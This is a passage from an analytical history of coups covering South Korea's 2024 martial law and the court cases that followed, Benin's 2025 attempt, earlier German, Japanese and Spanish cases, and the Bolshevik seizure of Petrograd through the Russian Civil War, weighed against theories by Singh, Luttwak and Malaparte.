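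Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) translates the Constitutional Court's ruling, which found that Yoon told the Special Warfare Command and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers had arrived to vote. He phoned the national police chief six times. His defence minister told the Defense Counterintelligence Command to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders. That command succeeded the one General Chun used to take power in 1979.

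But the troops were hesitant. Citizens gathered outside to protest, and many lawmakers climbed over the walls. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers left the building, and at about 4.30 a.m. Yoon said that he would lift the order. In *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, Kwak (2025) attributes the failure to the protesters, the soldiers' reluctance, the opposition's speed and the votes from both sides of the chamber.

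The result was closer than a unanimous vote suggests. The motion needed 151 votes, so Yoon could have blocked it by keeping out another 40 members. The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly could vote so promptly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that the country's democracy "barely survived". A commentary on ArcaMax is more reassuring, noting that people still remember the struggle for democracy before 1987 and that lawmakers are now better equipped to defend it. Those memories may partly explain why the troops held back, but a president with more obedient troops could probably have stopped the vote.

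The vote created common knowledge, much like a broadcast in Singh's theory, but only because soldiers and officials already accepted that the Assembly had the right to end martial law. The same vote by 190 protesters would have given the troops no reason to leave.

Yoon says that he was using a lawful presidential power. The courts have disagreed in several cases:

- **April 2025:** The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office.
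- **February 2026:** The Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection and gave his former defence minister 30 years, as Connor (2026) reports in *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. Yoon appealed, and a ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*.
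- **July 2026:** The Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, the first to become final. Yoon's offences included using presidential security forces to resist arrest, Kim (2026) writes in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.
- **September 2026:** Five former military commanders received between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). They had sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians.
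- **December 2026:** An appeals court reduced another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. That case concerned drone flights into North Korea, which he had ordered to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) explains.

According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the February court held that Yoon's decisive act was sending the army to stop the Assembly from working. It did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself. The sentences for commanders could therefore affect any future self-coup. An officer would normally be safest obeying an order from his lawful president, but South Korean officers now know that obeying can lead to many years in prison.

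### Benin, December 2025

The soldiers behind Benin's coup attempt had less force than the other plotters, but on the morning of 7 December 2025 they announced on state television that they had suspended the constitution and seized control. They had some reason to hope for public support. Ben Hammou and Powell write on allAfrica that one in three people in Benin told the polling organisation Afrobarometer they supported army rule, compared with less than 11 per cent in 2013. Yet the government was back in full control a day later.

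Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri of the National Guard led the plotters. According to a Radio France Internationale report in allAfrica's *Bénin* (2026), friendly countries including France and Nigeria helped to defeat him at the last moment. Nigeria said at the time that its fighter jets had helped to drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp, and that it had also sent ground troops. The French presidency said it had provided surveillance, observation and logistical support. Loyal Beninese soldiers were also fighting the plotters, so it is uncertain whether the coup would have succeeded without the foreign help.

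Plotters can't easily bluff a foreign force. Beninese officers who saw the broadcast had to guess what other Beninese officers would do, but Nigerian pilots could follow orders from Nigeria. The arrival of foreign troops can also change what local officers expect. In the earlier example of the 1,000 companies, twenty rebel companies faced a guard of equal size while everyone else waited. If 40 foreign companies join the guard, it outnumbers the rebels three to one. Once the waiting commanders put the coup's chances below 0.2, they start to back the government too.

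The Russians may have had a similar effect in Niger in August 2026. But foreigners have to act before local officers settle on a winner. After Niger's 2023 coup, West African governments threatened to intervene but never did, and the junta is still in power.

### Who has the right to rule

In most of these cases, it mattered whom people regarded as entitled to give orders. Orbach uses the attempts in Germany and Japan to argue that Singh is wrong to dismiss this kind of belief. Both attempts partly support Singh, since officers changed sides as the news changed. But Orbach thinks some claims of victory could never have convinced these officers, however skilfully the plotters made them.

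In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents believed that soldiers would not follow senior officers against Hitler while he was alive, even after his military failures. The coup therefore depended on killing him. After the bomb failed to kill him, the plotters kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this no longer sounded credible. Orbach says they might have won by seizing the radio stations and cutting Hitler off from the country for long enough, though he thinks this would have been extremely difficult.

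The Japanese rebels of February 1936 regarded their emperor as divine and wanted only to replace his "traitorous advisors" with themselves and their supporters. On the first day, the generals who favoured the coup were better placed than those who opposed it, and some undecided officers seemed to be starting to think it would win. But the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if his generals didn't act. After that, nobody important could support the rebels. The army took three days to end the revolt because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

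An earlier group of plotters, a secret society of mid-ranking Japanese officers called the Cherry Blossom Society, planned to massacre the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. It dropped two attempts in the early 1930s when it became clear that senior generals had withdrawn their support or were about to resist. Singh's theory explains this without reference to the emperor. Officers in the Japanese army therefore commonly calculated who would win, but the emperor could override those calculations.

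Beliefs about who may rule can affect an officer's choice in two ways. He may refuse to join a coup because he himself thinks that the emperor's word is final. Or he may not believe this but refuse because he knows that his soldiers do, in which case he is still playing a coordination game.

In the earlier example, a false claim of victory could win over about 240 of the 1,000 companies. But if only one soldier in twenty would follow his commander against the emperor, the 240 commanders would bring only as many men as 12 full companies. The rest of their soldiers, enough for 228 companies, would be free to fight for the emperor. A commander who foresees this has little reason to raise his estimate of the coup's chances when he hears the claim.

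Singh says that a television broadcast defeated the 1981 coup attempt in Spain. King Juan Carlos appeared in military uniform and condemned the coup while it was under way. The broadcast probably worked because he was king and commander-in-chief, and some of the plotters had claimed to be acting in his name. Someone without his authority could hardly have stopped the coup with the same airtime.

These cases therefore limit the coordination account without refuting it. Predicting whether a claim of victory will work requires knowing whom soldiers regard as entitled to rule and how strongly they feel about it. Politics may have seemed to matter so little to the officers Singh interviewed because several of Ghana's rulers had themselves come to power in coups, so an officer had no particular reason to think his men would die for them.

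### Whether many media channels protect governments

Most of the coups in Singh's data happened when governments had one national broadcaster that plotters could seize in a night. He accepts that satellite and cable television have complicated this. Orbach goes further and calls Singh's emphasis on the broadcast "a little dated", because in a modern country it is nearly impossible to silence every television station, website and social media account.

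The South Korean case supports Orbach's argument. Yoon's martial law decree put all media under military control, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* notes. But the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, asked people in a livestream to come to the National Assembly, according to the American magazine Reason. Martial law ended before the army could have enforced the decree on millions of phones.

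Plotters may also find it harder to create common knowledge when their audience is split among many channels. Singh raised this objection to Guaidó's use of Twitter, but he thinks it is too early to know how social media will affect coups. He thinks it will matter more as it comes to reach large numbers of people at once, as television does.

A government trying to rally its supporters needs common knowledge as much as the plotters do. Erdoğan created it within minutes, using a phone and a private television channel. If having many media channels made common knowledge impossible, his appeal should have failed too. So perhaps having many channels only changes who can create it. Orbach's advice to both sides is consistent with this. He expects future coups to be won by whoever has gained media allies beforehand and can make the other side's news look fake. He thinks this makes coups more like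 election campaigns than Singh would like.

Coup plotters and their opponents were trying to silence each other before the internet existed. Neither side managed it in Moscow in 1991. The plotters controlled Soviet state television, yet its main evening news programme showed Yeltsin standing on a tank and denouncing them.

Having more channels for news doesn't seem to have made successful coups rare. Most of the recent African attempts succeeded, even though smartphones were common in many of the countries where they took place. This is weak evidence, because plotters who expected to lose control of the news may never have launched a coup.

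Plotters probably find it harder to keep a ruler off the air, but this helps only a ruler whom people are willing to defend. In August 2023, soldiers in Gabon put President Ali Bongo under house arrest after his family had ruled for more than half a century. He got a video out, as Erdoğan had, and asked his friends around the world to "make noise", but people in the capital were already in the streets celebrating his fall.

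## The Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in 1917

In October 1917 the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, took Petrograd (now St Petersburg), then Russia's capital, in about two days with very little bloodshed. The city's garrison had roughly 150,000 soldiers, and millions more were at the front, but hardly anyone was willing to defend the Provisional Government when it fell.

Anyone who argues that a handful of people can seize a great power is likely to cite the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, but historians disagree about whether it was a coup. It is strong evidence for the argument if a small party acted alone, but much weaker if most of the city's workers and soldiers supported the party.

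Historians usually date these events by the calendar Russia still used, which ran 13 days behind the modern one, so the "October Revolution" of 25 October took place on 7 November by modern dating.

### A government without its own soldiers

In February 1917, strikes and demonstrations broke out in Petrograd, and the garrison's regiments joined them one after another. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated, and a Provisional Government of liberals took over. Moderate socialists later joined it. The government was supposed to rule only until voters elected a Constituent Assembly, which would design a permanent political system.

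Workers and soldiers also elected councils, called soviets, and the one in Petrograd soon had more authority over the garrison than the government did. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, attributes much of this authority to the Soviet's Order Number One. The order gave elected committees of soldiers control of all weapons and required soldiers to obey the government's military orders only if these didn't conflict with the Soviet's. The Soviet also made the government promise not to disarm troops who had taken part in the revolution or remove them from the city.

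In April, a few regiments joined protests against the government's foreign policy. General Lavr Kornilov, who then commanded the Petrograd district, ordered them back to barracks. They ignored him and stopped only when the Soviet's leaders told them to.

The old police force had collapsed, so the government depended on these soldiers to keep order. Most were poorly trained wartime recruits from peasant families. Many had served at the front, and above all they didn't want to go back.

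### The failures of July and August

On 3 July, the First Machine Gun Regiment received new orders to send men and weapons to the front. Its soldiers went into the streets instead, hoping to bring down the government and make the Soviet take power. The units in which the Bolsheviks had been most active joined them, along with many workers. Most of the Bolshevik Central Committee had not wanted a rising yet, and the committee agreed to lead this one only after it had begun.

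At the height of these "July Days", according to Rabinowitch, the government and the Soviet were completely at the mercy of the demonstrators, because almost no troops in the city would help either body. But several regiments that had been among the first to rebel in February stayed in their barracks, and others joined the demonstrations for only a few hours. The soldiers then heard that loyal troops were coming from the front, and saw documents, released to discredit Lenin, that supposedly proved he was a German agent. Regiments that had been neutral then came to the government's aid.

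The neutral regiments moved before the reinforcements arrived, which fits Singh's theory that soldiers side with the expected winner. But soldiers who believed the story about Lenin had a reason to turn against the Bolsheviks whoever was winning.

Leon Trotsky writes in *The History of the Russian Revolution* that the Bolsheviks could have seized Petrograd in July but could not have held it. He directed the October rising and wrote about it in exile more than a decade later, so he had reasons to defend its timing and legitimacy. But Lenin also doubted at the time that the Bolsheviks could hold the city, because he expected most peasants and most soldiers at the front to oppose a Bolshevik government.

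The next threat to the government came from the right. Kornilov, by now commander-in-chief, sent troops towards Petrograd at the end of August. Rabinowitch regards this as a blundering attempt to set up a military dictatorship. Richard Pipes, whose book *The Russian Revolution* (1990) is highly critical of the Bolsheviks, argues that Kornilov wasn't plotting against the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky. The economist Bryan Caplan explains Pipes's argument in *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, IV*.

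Kerensky treated Kornilov's advance as a revolt. His government freed Bolsheviks from prison and let their supporters have weapons. Railway workers held up Kornilov's trains, agitators talked to his soldiers, and the advance collapsed almost without fighting. Kornilov held the highest command in the army, which in Luttwak's account should have made thousands of people obey him out of habit. But that habit had largely disappeared since February, so his rank gave him much less power than General Chun's did in South Korea in 1979.

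### What had changed by October

The Kornilov affair destroyed whatever loyalty the garrison still had to Kerensky. Soldiers knew that he had negotiated with Kornilov beforehand about restoring the death penalty and officers' powers, and many concluded that the two men had conspired against them. Officers could barely get routine duties done. The Bolsheviks had warned of a counter-revolution and now seemed to have been right. They went on to win majorities in the soviets of Petrograd, Moscow and some of the regions (Rabinowitch, preface to his latest book, University of Pittsburgh Press, 2026).

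In mid-September Lenin, who was hiding in Finland, wrote to the Central Committee demanding that it organise the overthrow of the government at once. The committee ignored his demand and apparently considered burning his letters. On 10 October it resolved to prepare an armed rising, with only Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev voting against. But it set no date, and more than a week later the party had done little beyond discussing the plan.

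The party's own reports were discouraging. At a meeting on 15 October, eight of 19 district representatives thought the masses were ready to fight, about six found the mood unclear, and five said that people did not want to come out. Three days later, Kamenev all but revealed the plan in a newspaper. Most coup plots would probably have ended in arrests at that point, but Kerensky's government lacked the troops to act on its week's warning.

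On 5 October, as German forces advanced along the Baltic coast, Kerensky directed the district commander to prepare his troops for transfer to the front. This gave the Bolsheviks the cause they needed. The soldiers quickly decided that Kerensky wanted them gone so that he could crush the revolution. Rabinowitch thinks the government did see the German threat as an excellent excuse to get rid of its most unruly troops. Almost all the major regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now declared that they had no confidence in the government and would support the Petrograd Soviet.

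The transfer order also gave soldiers less reason to stay loyal. In the earlier example of the 1,000 companies, a commander who backed a government that survived got 0, while one who waited got −1. Suppose that backing the government now means obeying its order to go to the trenches, and so is worth −2 even if the government survives. Waiting is then better however likely the government is to win. Kerensky therefore could not have saved himself just by persuading people that he was winning, as Erdoğan did in 2016.

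### Taking over the garrison

On 16 October the Petrograd Soviet set up a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to organise the defence of the capital. A member of the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' moderate Marxist rivals, had first proposed such a committee while asking the soldiers to prepare for the transfer. The new committee had about 66 members from several parties, and its first chairman was a young Left Socialist Revolutionary, from the radical wing of the main peasant party. In practice, Trotsky and the leaders of the Bolshevik Military Organization, the party's branch for soldiers, controlled the committee.

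From 20 October, the committee sent its own commissars to regiments and arms depots to replace the government's. The soldiers welcomed nearly all of them. On the evening of the 21st, its delegates demanded that the district commander, Colonel Polkovnikov, let the committee approve his orders to the troops. When he refused, the committee persuaded almost the whole garrison to treat orders as invalid unless the committee had countersigned them.

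By 23 October the government had lost control of both the garrison and the distribution of weapons, and nobody had fired a shot. Trotsky considered the outcome at least three-quarters settled by then, and Rabinowitch thinks he was nearly right. The part of a coup that Luttwak regards as its core had therefore happened before the armed action that people usually remember.

The committee presented each step as a defence of the Soviet and of the coming national Congress of Soviets. This mattered because many soldiers would not act for the Bolsheviks alone. Trotsky quotes many local reports that troops would come out if the Soviet called them but not if the party did, and one regiment would move only on the Congress's orders. Lenin had wanted the party to strike in its own name, and Rabinowitch thinks the result might have been a disaster if he had got his way in September.

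### From the printing works to the Winter Palace

The government made the first armed move. At 5.30 a.m. on 24 October, a detachment of officer cadets closed the Bolshevik printing works and smashed the plates. The committee sent soldiers to reopen it, and the newspaper came out a few hours late. The government also ordered the cruiser *Aurora* to leave the city, but the committee told its crew to stay, and they did. In the afternoon, cadets raised most of the bridges to separate the workers' districts from the centre. Armed workers and soldiers argued with or threatened the guards until they gave way.

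The Bolsheviks won over some of the government's troops that day with speeches. A bicycle battalion had come from the front in July to put down the rising, and the government still counted on it. Trotsky describes a meeting at which the battalion heard speakers from both sides, himself included, and all but thirty of its men voted for his resolution. The cyclists who had been guarding the Winter Palace, the seat of the government, then refused to keep protecting it.

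The main operation began at about 2 a.m. on 25 October, when small detachments started to occupy the railway stations, the power station and other key points. According to Trotsky, the committee assigned 21 soldiers to the power station and 50 to the food warehouses, about 40 sailors took the State Bank, and a single company took the telephone exchange at seven in the morning. None of these detachments met resistance. At the telegraph office, two soldiers with rifles had been enough the day before, because the regiment that supplied the sentries was already on the committee's side.

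Kerensky spent the night looking for troops. The Cossacks, cavalry whom the government thought more reliable than the infantry, asked whether the infantry would come out too. The answer was vague, and Jacobin's *The Day That Shook the World* (2017) reports that most of them then declined to act alone as "live targets". A doctor looking for defenders later recalled hearing from reliable sources that one regiment or another was ready to help, but each time he telephoned the barracks, the soldiers refused.

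On the morning of the 25th, Kerensky left by car to look for help at the front. At about ten o'clock the committee announced that it had overthrown the government, although the other ministers were still in the Winter Palace.

The committee had promised to take the palace by noon but needed another 14 hours. Its plan for surrounding the building was too complicated, and sailors from the naval base at Kronstadt arrived late because it had called them late. At first nobody could find a red lantern, the planned signal to open fire. Cadets, some Cossacks, forty decorated veterans and a company of a women's battalion were inside the palace. Trotsky puts their peak number at between 1,500 and 2,000, but many left or surrendered during the evening, including the Cossacks, who left at about nine.

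Gunners in the fortress across the river fired 35 shells, but only two hit the palace. Trotsky suspected that the gunners aimed high on purpose. Meanwhile, so many attackers were slipping in through side doors that it became hard to tell who was taking whom prisoner. The attackers then entered in large numbers and arrested the ministers at 2.10 a.m. on 26 October.

Many people in Petrograd hardly noticed the seizure. The American journalist John Reed, in an eyewitness account republished by Standard Ebooks, described trams running and shops open while it happened. Theatres put on their shows that evening while the Winter Palace was under fire.

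The Congress of Soviets opened late on the 25th, before the palace had fallen. Many Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries walked out in protest at the uprising. The remaining delegates declared that the Congress was taking power and approved an all-Bolshevik government.

### How many people took part

Nobody counted the participants at the time. These are the best available estimates, although most of them come from Trotsky:

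| Group | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison in and around Petrograd, February 1917 | 215,000 to 300,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Garrison by the autumn | About 150,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Force that occupied the key points on the night of 24–25 October | A few thousand Red Guards (armed workers), 2,000 to 3,000 sailors and about 20 infantry companies | Trotsky |
| Everyone who took part from 2 a.m. on the 25th to 2 a.m. on the 26th | 25,000 to 30,000 at most | Trotsky |
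| Units hostile to the Bolsheviks | 5,000 to 6,000 cadets, three Cossack regiments, a bicycle battalion and some armoured cars | Trotsky |
| Reinforcements from Kronstadt | About 5,000 | Trotsky |
| Defenders of the Winter Palace | 1,500 to 2,000 at most, later 1,000 or fewer | Trotsky |
| Dead and wounded at the palace | A few | Trotsky |

The estimate of the overnight force depends on company size, which varied widely in these reserve regiments. Assuming 3,000 Red Guards and 2,500 sailors, the force numbered 7,500 if each of the 20 companies had 100 men, and 15,500 if each had 500. The force that took the key points was therefore equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the garrison. Counting everyone who joined over the next day raises this to 17 to 20 per cent.

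Both figures are large compared with those for many coups. The force behind Turkey's 2016 attempt was about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, although that is a share of the whole country's forces and not of one city's garrison. The Bolshevik force was well under 1 per cent of the whole Russian army.

The cadets and Cossacks hostile to the Bolsheviks might together have matched the lower estimate for the overnight force in nominal strength. But most of them never fought, and those who did were in the wrong place. At the palace, the men from Kronstadt alone outnumbered the defenders by between 2.5 and 5 to 1.

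### Coup or revolution

Soviet historians described October as a mass rising under a disciplined party and a brilliant leader. Many Western historians have seen it as a well-executed military coup by a small, authoritarian organisation without much popular support. In *How the Bolsheviks Won* (Jacobin, 2017), Rabinowitch explains that his research led him away from both views.

Pipes argues forcefully that a small minority captured power in October, and he stresses how much Kerensky's leniency helped them. By 10 October, all but 27 of the Bolsheviks arrested after July were free. Pipes also denies that the Congress of Soviets gave the new government any real mandate, because he thinks the Bolsheviks had filled the congress with their supporters and allies.

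Rabinowitch describes the Bolsheviks as a mass party with roots in Petrograd's factories and barracks. In his account, the party was fairly decentralised, and its leaders argued openly and adjusted their plans to what workers and soldiers would accept. He thinks this helped the party win. The historian Smith notes in *Year One in Petrograd* that Rabinowitch's book *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976) rejected the idea of a military coup by an ultra-disciplined party.

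Trotsky accepts that the last stage of the seizure looked like a conspiracy. He argues that the Bolsheviks could complete it with so few people because an overwhelming majority in the workers' districts and barracks already supported them.

The size of the Bolshevik party is evidence against the idea that a tiny conspiracy took Petrograd. History Hit's *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?* puts membership at 24,000 at the start of 1917 and 240,000 by the summer, compared with about a million for the Socialist Revolutionaries, though most of the 240,000 had no part in planning the rising. Inside the garrison the party stayed small for a long time. In mid-May the Bolshevik Military Organization had slightly more than 1,000 members in Petrograd, about half a per cent of the soldiers there. But its newspaper printed 50,000 copies, half of them for the garrison, so its influence extended far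 beyond its members.

The soviet majorities support Rabinowitch on Petrograd, but Pipes has the stronger case for the country as a whole. In the elections to the Constituent Assembly, held after the Bolsheviks seized power, they won 24 per cent of the vote and the Socialist Revolutionaries 40.4 per cent, according to Caplan's figures. Yet the Bolsheviks came first in Petrograd and Moscow and did especially well among soldiers, so most of their support was where it could decide who governed.

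Supporting the soviets also did not mean supporting a Bolshevik dictatorship. Most of the garrison wanted a government of several socialist parties that answered to the soviets. The Congress claimed to act on the will of the great majority of workers, soldiers and peasants. In *Lenin and the Demands of 1917*, the philosopher Peter Hallward (2024) quotes this declaration as evidence of how much the Bolsheviks appealed to the popular will. But Hallward also shows that Lenin's support for the soviets had always depended on their adopting his policy. When they sided with the moderates in July, he argued for a few weeks that the time for soviet power had passed.

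The historian Robert Daniels argues that the fighting of 24 and 25 October caused the Bolsheviks' final break with the moderate socialists and so made one-party rule possible. If he is right, a small group did have a decisive influence, but more on who replaced Kerensky than on whether he fell. Without the rising, the Congress of Soviets might have produced a coalition.

The garrison's conduct is the hardest evidence for either side to explain. A conspiracy without popular support would not have won the votes of nearly every regiment. But Trotsky's organised and disciplined majority is hard to reconcile with Rabinowitch's account, in which only a fairly small percentage of the soldiers were politically active in September. One historian of the Red Guards complained that armed workers had taken the buildings while the garrison was "semi-passive". Trotsky replied that the workers could do so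 only because the soldiers supported them or at least didn't get in their way. His reply is a good one, but it implies that the garrison contributed mainly by not resisting.

The October seizure of power was not clearly a coup or a revolution. It was an illegal and overt attack on the head of the government, and soldiers took part from the start, as in a coup. But it was led by a party outside the government, and months of popular pressure had prepared the way, as in a revolution. The Soviet was also hard to classify, because it had no legal right to command the army but most of the garrison obeyed it.

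### Malaparte's technicians

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte drew a bolder lesson than Pipes. *Coup d'État: The Technique of Revolution* (1931) credits the victory to Trotsky's tactics rather than Lenin's political strategy. Malaparte argues that a small squad of trained specialists could paralyse a modern state by seizing its railways, power stations and telephones, whatever the public thought. He criticises European revolutionaries for attributing the Bolsheviks' success to Russia's peculiar condition and Kerensky's blunders. Trotsky quotes him as believing that the same methods would have worked against the French statesman Raymond Poincaré.

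Malaparte is right that very few people took some of the most important buildings, but they needed help, or at least indifference, from the soldiers already there. At the State Bank, the squad on guard did nothing to stop the 40 sailors. If the guards had been loyal to Kerensky, they could have barred the doors and telephoned for help, and the sailors would have needed a regiment to support them.

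The Bolsheviks' opponents tried the same technique four days later, on 29 October, when officer cadets seized the Petrograd telephone exchange as part of an attempt to reverse the takeover. The cadets were trained soldiers and chose one of Malaparte's favourite targets, but the garrison didn't join them and they lost the building the same day. In Moscow, the Bolsheviks had to fight for about a week even though, according to one of their commanders, they outnumbered their opponents ten to one.

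The plotters in Petrograd won despite poor technique, and couldn't even find a lantern. So Malaparte can't easily be defended by blaming poor technique in the other cases, even though the cadets were badly organised and the commander in Moscow blamed his own side's ignorance of street fighting. Technical skill probably affects how long a takeover lasts and how many people die, but it can't explain why no regiment came to the palace.

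### What Kerensky lacked

A small force might still have changed the outcome, as in Niger in 2026. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist who witnessed the revolution, thought that on 23 October and the following night "a good detachment of 500 men" could have captured the Bolshevik headquarters and everyone in it. Trotsky replies that Kerensky had no such detachment and could not have assembled one from different units without giving himself away. He adds that the Bolsheviks had other headquarters in reserve, and that tens of thousands of armed or half-armed men would have come to help. It is doubtful that so many would have come, since the party's own organisers had found people reluctant a week earlier. But Trotsky seems right that Kerensky had no such detachment. On the last night, the minister in charge of defending the palace telephoned a colleague and asked what kind of party couldn't send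 300 armed men.

Rabinowitch also thinks the Bolsheviks might have failed if they had faced a few disciplined and well-armed units. The failed rising in July supports him. The party already had thousands of armed supporters in control of the streets, but troops were on their way from the front and neutral regiments turned against the rising. In October, the reinforcements Kerensky called for didn't arrive. A third bicycle battalion set out, stopped on the way and telegraphed the Petrograd Soviet to ask why it had been sent.

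The case therefore supports the claim that a force much smaller than an army can seize a capital, but the Bolsheviks succeeded mostly because the government had lost the garrison's support. It had kept Russia in an unpopular war and tried to send the garrison to fight in it, and after the Kornilov affair soldiers of every political opinion distrusted it. The Bolsheviks recognized how much the garrison mattered and spent eight months winning it over, or at least making sure that it wouldn't fight for anyone else. A force of the same size could not expect the same result against a government with even a few thousand committed defenders.

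The garrison's soldiers had let the Bolsheviks take power, but they were much less useful afterward. Rabinowitch writes that when the Bolsheviks had to fight to keep power, the sailors and Red Guards proved more reliable than the garrison.

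## How the Bolsheviks held Russia, 1917–1922

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in about two days, but they needed three more years to defeat their main opponents in a civil war, and the last Japanese troops did not withdraw until 1922. Many coup leaders consolidate power by replacing some ministers and generals, whereas the Bolsheviks had to raise an army of millions and fight a war that was close to a conquest of their own country.

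### The first challenges

Kerensky came back within days of leaving Petrograd, with several hundred Cossacks under General Pyotr Krasnov. They took two towns south of the capital before sailors, Red Guards and soldiers stopped them at the Pulkovo heights on 30 October. Few of the infantry Kerensky had hoped for arrived. The Cossacks agreed to a truce, and Kerensky escaped in disguise.

Moscow was harder to take. Sumpf (2014), in *Russian Civil War*, describes several days of violent and hesitant street fighting there, and hundreds of people died. In some other towns the garrison had already decided the outcome. The revolutionary Victor Serge writes that the rising in Kazan, on the Volga, succeeded before the one in Petrograd had begun. According to a participant he quotes, the local Bolsheviks couldn't have refused power because the soldiers wouldn't have let them.

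Detachments of soldiers and armed workers then travelled by rail to places that rejected the new government. They met little effective resistance, and by February 1918 no major centre openly opposed Petrograd, according to *International Responses to the Russian Civil War (Russian Empire)* (Mawdsley, 2014). In March, Lenin said that starting a revolution in a country like Russia had been "as easy as lifting a feather" (*Extracts from Lenin's Speech to the Seventh Congress*, 1918).

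Running the state was harder. Luttwak expects officials to keep obeying whoever occupies the right offices, but in Petrograd many civil servants went on strike, and the State Bank refused to give the new government money. In mid-November the Bolsheviks got five million roubles from the bank by threatening force. The strike faded over the winter, as officials ran out of money and the government dismissed or replaced them. Obedience returned only after the Bolsheviks had shown they would last longer than a few weeks.

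### The Constituent Assembly

The Bolsheviks let the election to the Constituent Assembly go ahead in November 1917 and lost it. Sumpf gives the Socialist Revolutionaries 370 of the 707 seats and the Bolsheviks 175. When the Assembly met on 18 January 1918 (New Style), it chose the Socialist Revolutionary Viktor Chernov as chairman and rejected the Bolsheviks' programme. Early the next morning, the commander of the guard told the deputies to leave because his men were tired. Red Guards kept the deputies from meeting again and attacked unarmed demonstrators who supported the Assembly.

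Soldiers in Seoul left in 2024 after parliament voted, because they accepted its right to decide, but the men guarding the Constituent Assembly did not accept that the Assembly had such a right. Most of the Assembly's voters were peasants in distant villages who had already begun taking the landowners' fields and had no urgent reason to fight for the Assembly.

The Bolsheviks quickly provided a substitute in the form of a new Congress of Soviets. *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, IV* quotes Pipes as saying that they reserved 94 per cent of the seats for themselves and their allies, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries. This was more than three times the share the election would have given them. The congress then recognised Lenin's government as legitimate.

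Closing the Assembly took only a few guards and some shooting, but it gave the Bolsheviks' enemies a claim to be Russia's rightful government. Socialist Revolutionaries used this claim when they set up a rival government in Samara, on the Volga, five months later.

### Peace with Germany

Russia was still at war with Germany and its allies, and the old army was going home. When the Bolsheviks withdrew from peace talks in February 1918, the Germans advanced and easily defeated the few units sent to stop them. The Seventh Bolshevik Party Congress' *Resolutions for Peace and War* (1918) accepted "the most onerous and humiliating peace treaty", giving as the first reason that "we have no army".

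Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March, Russia gave up Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic territories. Sumpf puts the loss at 26 per cent of the pre-war population, 32 per cent of agricultural production, 23 per cent of industrial output and 75 per cent of coal and iron. The treaty outraged many officers, and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries quit the government over it.

The Treaty of Brest-Litovsk also saved the Bolsheviks. Mawdsley explains that Germany's conservative leaders preferred Lenin's weak government, for the time being, to the alternatives. Any government that wanted to fight on would have been worse for them. The Bolsheviks therefore survived the spring of 1918 partly because Germany, which had the strongest army in the region, did not want to remove them. Lenin thought they were doomed anyway without a revolution in Germany. The communist revolution he wanted there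 failed, but the Allies defeated Germany in November and the treaty lapsed.

### Raising an army

The next threat came from about 30,000 Czech and Slovak soldiers, most of them former prisoners of war. They were crossing Siberia by train to fight in France when they mutinied in May 1918, fearing that the Bolsheviks would disarm them. They and local opponents of the Bolsheviks soon controlled the central Volga region and much of the railway across Siberia. A force about the size of the one that took Petrograd had overturned Bolshevik rule across thousands of kilometres, largely because, as in Petrograd, hardly anyone was organised to resist it.

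The Bolsheviks had first tried to build an army from volunteers. They hoped for 300,000 workers from Moscow in February 1918 and got about 20,000, according to Figes (1990), in *The Red Army and Mass Mobilization during the Russian Civil War 1918-1920*. After the Czechoslovak mutiny they turned to conscription. The army grew enormously, but most of its men never fought, as Figes's figures show:

| Date | Men on the army's books | Active fighters |
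|---|---|---|
| May 1918 | 306,000 | No estimate |
| January 1919 | 800,000 | No estimate |
| Spring 1919 | 1.8 million | 383,000 |
| January 1920 | 3 million | No estimate |
| June 1920 | 4.6 million | 338,000 |
| October 1920 | Nearly 5.5 million | 700,000 at most |
| January 1922 | 1.4 million | No estimate |

The rest were training, ill, in reserve, on labour duty or missing. Many deserters appeared in the figures twice, because they rejoined through a different unit while their old one kept claiming their rations. Figes thinks no more than 500,000 of the fighters in October 1920 had proper weapons.

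Conscription at first depended on the peasants' consent. An official drawing up a list of eligible men needed up to fifty kinds of information about them, most of which only the village commune had. In 1919 only 28 per cent of rural townships had a military office. In the summer of 1918 the government called up 275,000 men in the areas nearest the fighting, and 40,000 came in the first two months. Another scheme, in 1919, was supposed to raise 118,000 men but had raised 13,633 by mid-June.

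The army also lost men about as fast as it gained them. Between June 1919 and June 1920 the authorities registered 2.6 million desertions, while the army grew by 2.7 million. Most of these deserters had failed to report on time or gone home for a while, often for the harvest. The Bolsheviks couldn't stop this by terror. In the last seven months of 1919, courts sentenced 612 deserters to death, about one for every 2,500 registered desertions, though commanders may have shot others without trial. Taking hostages and burning villages mostly drove more men into the "Greens", bands of deserters and peasants who fought in the woods.

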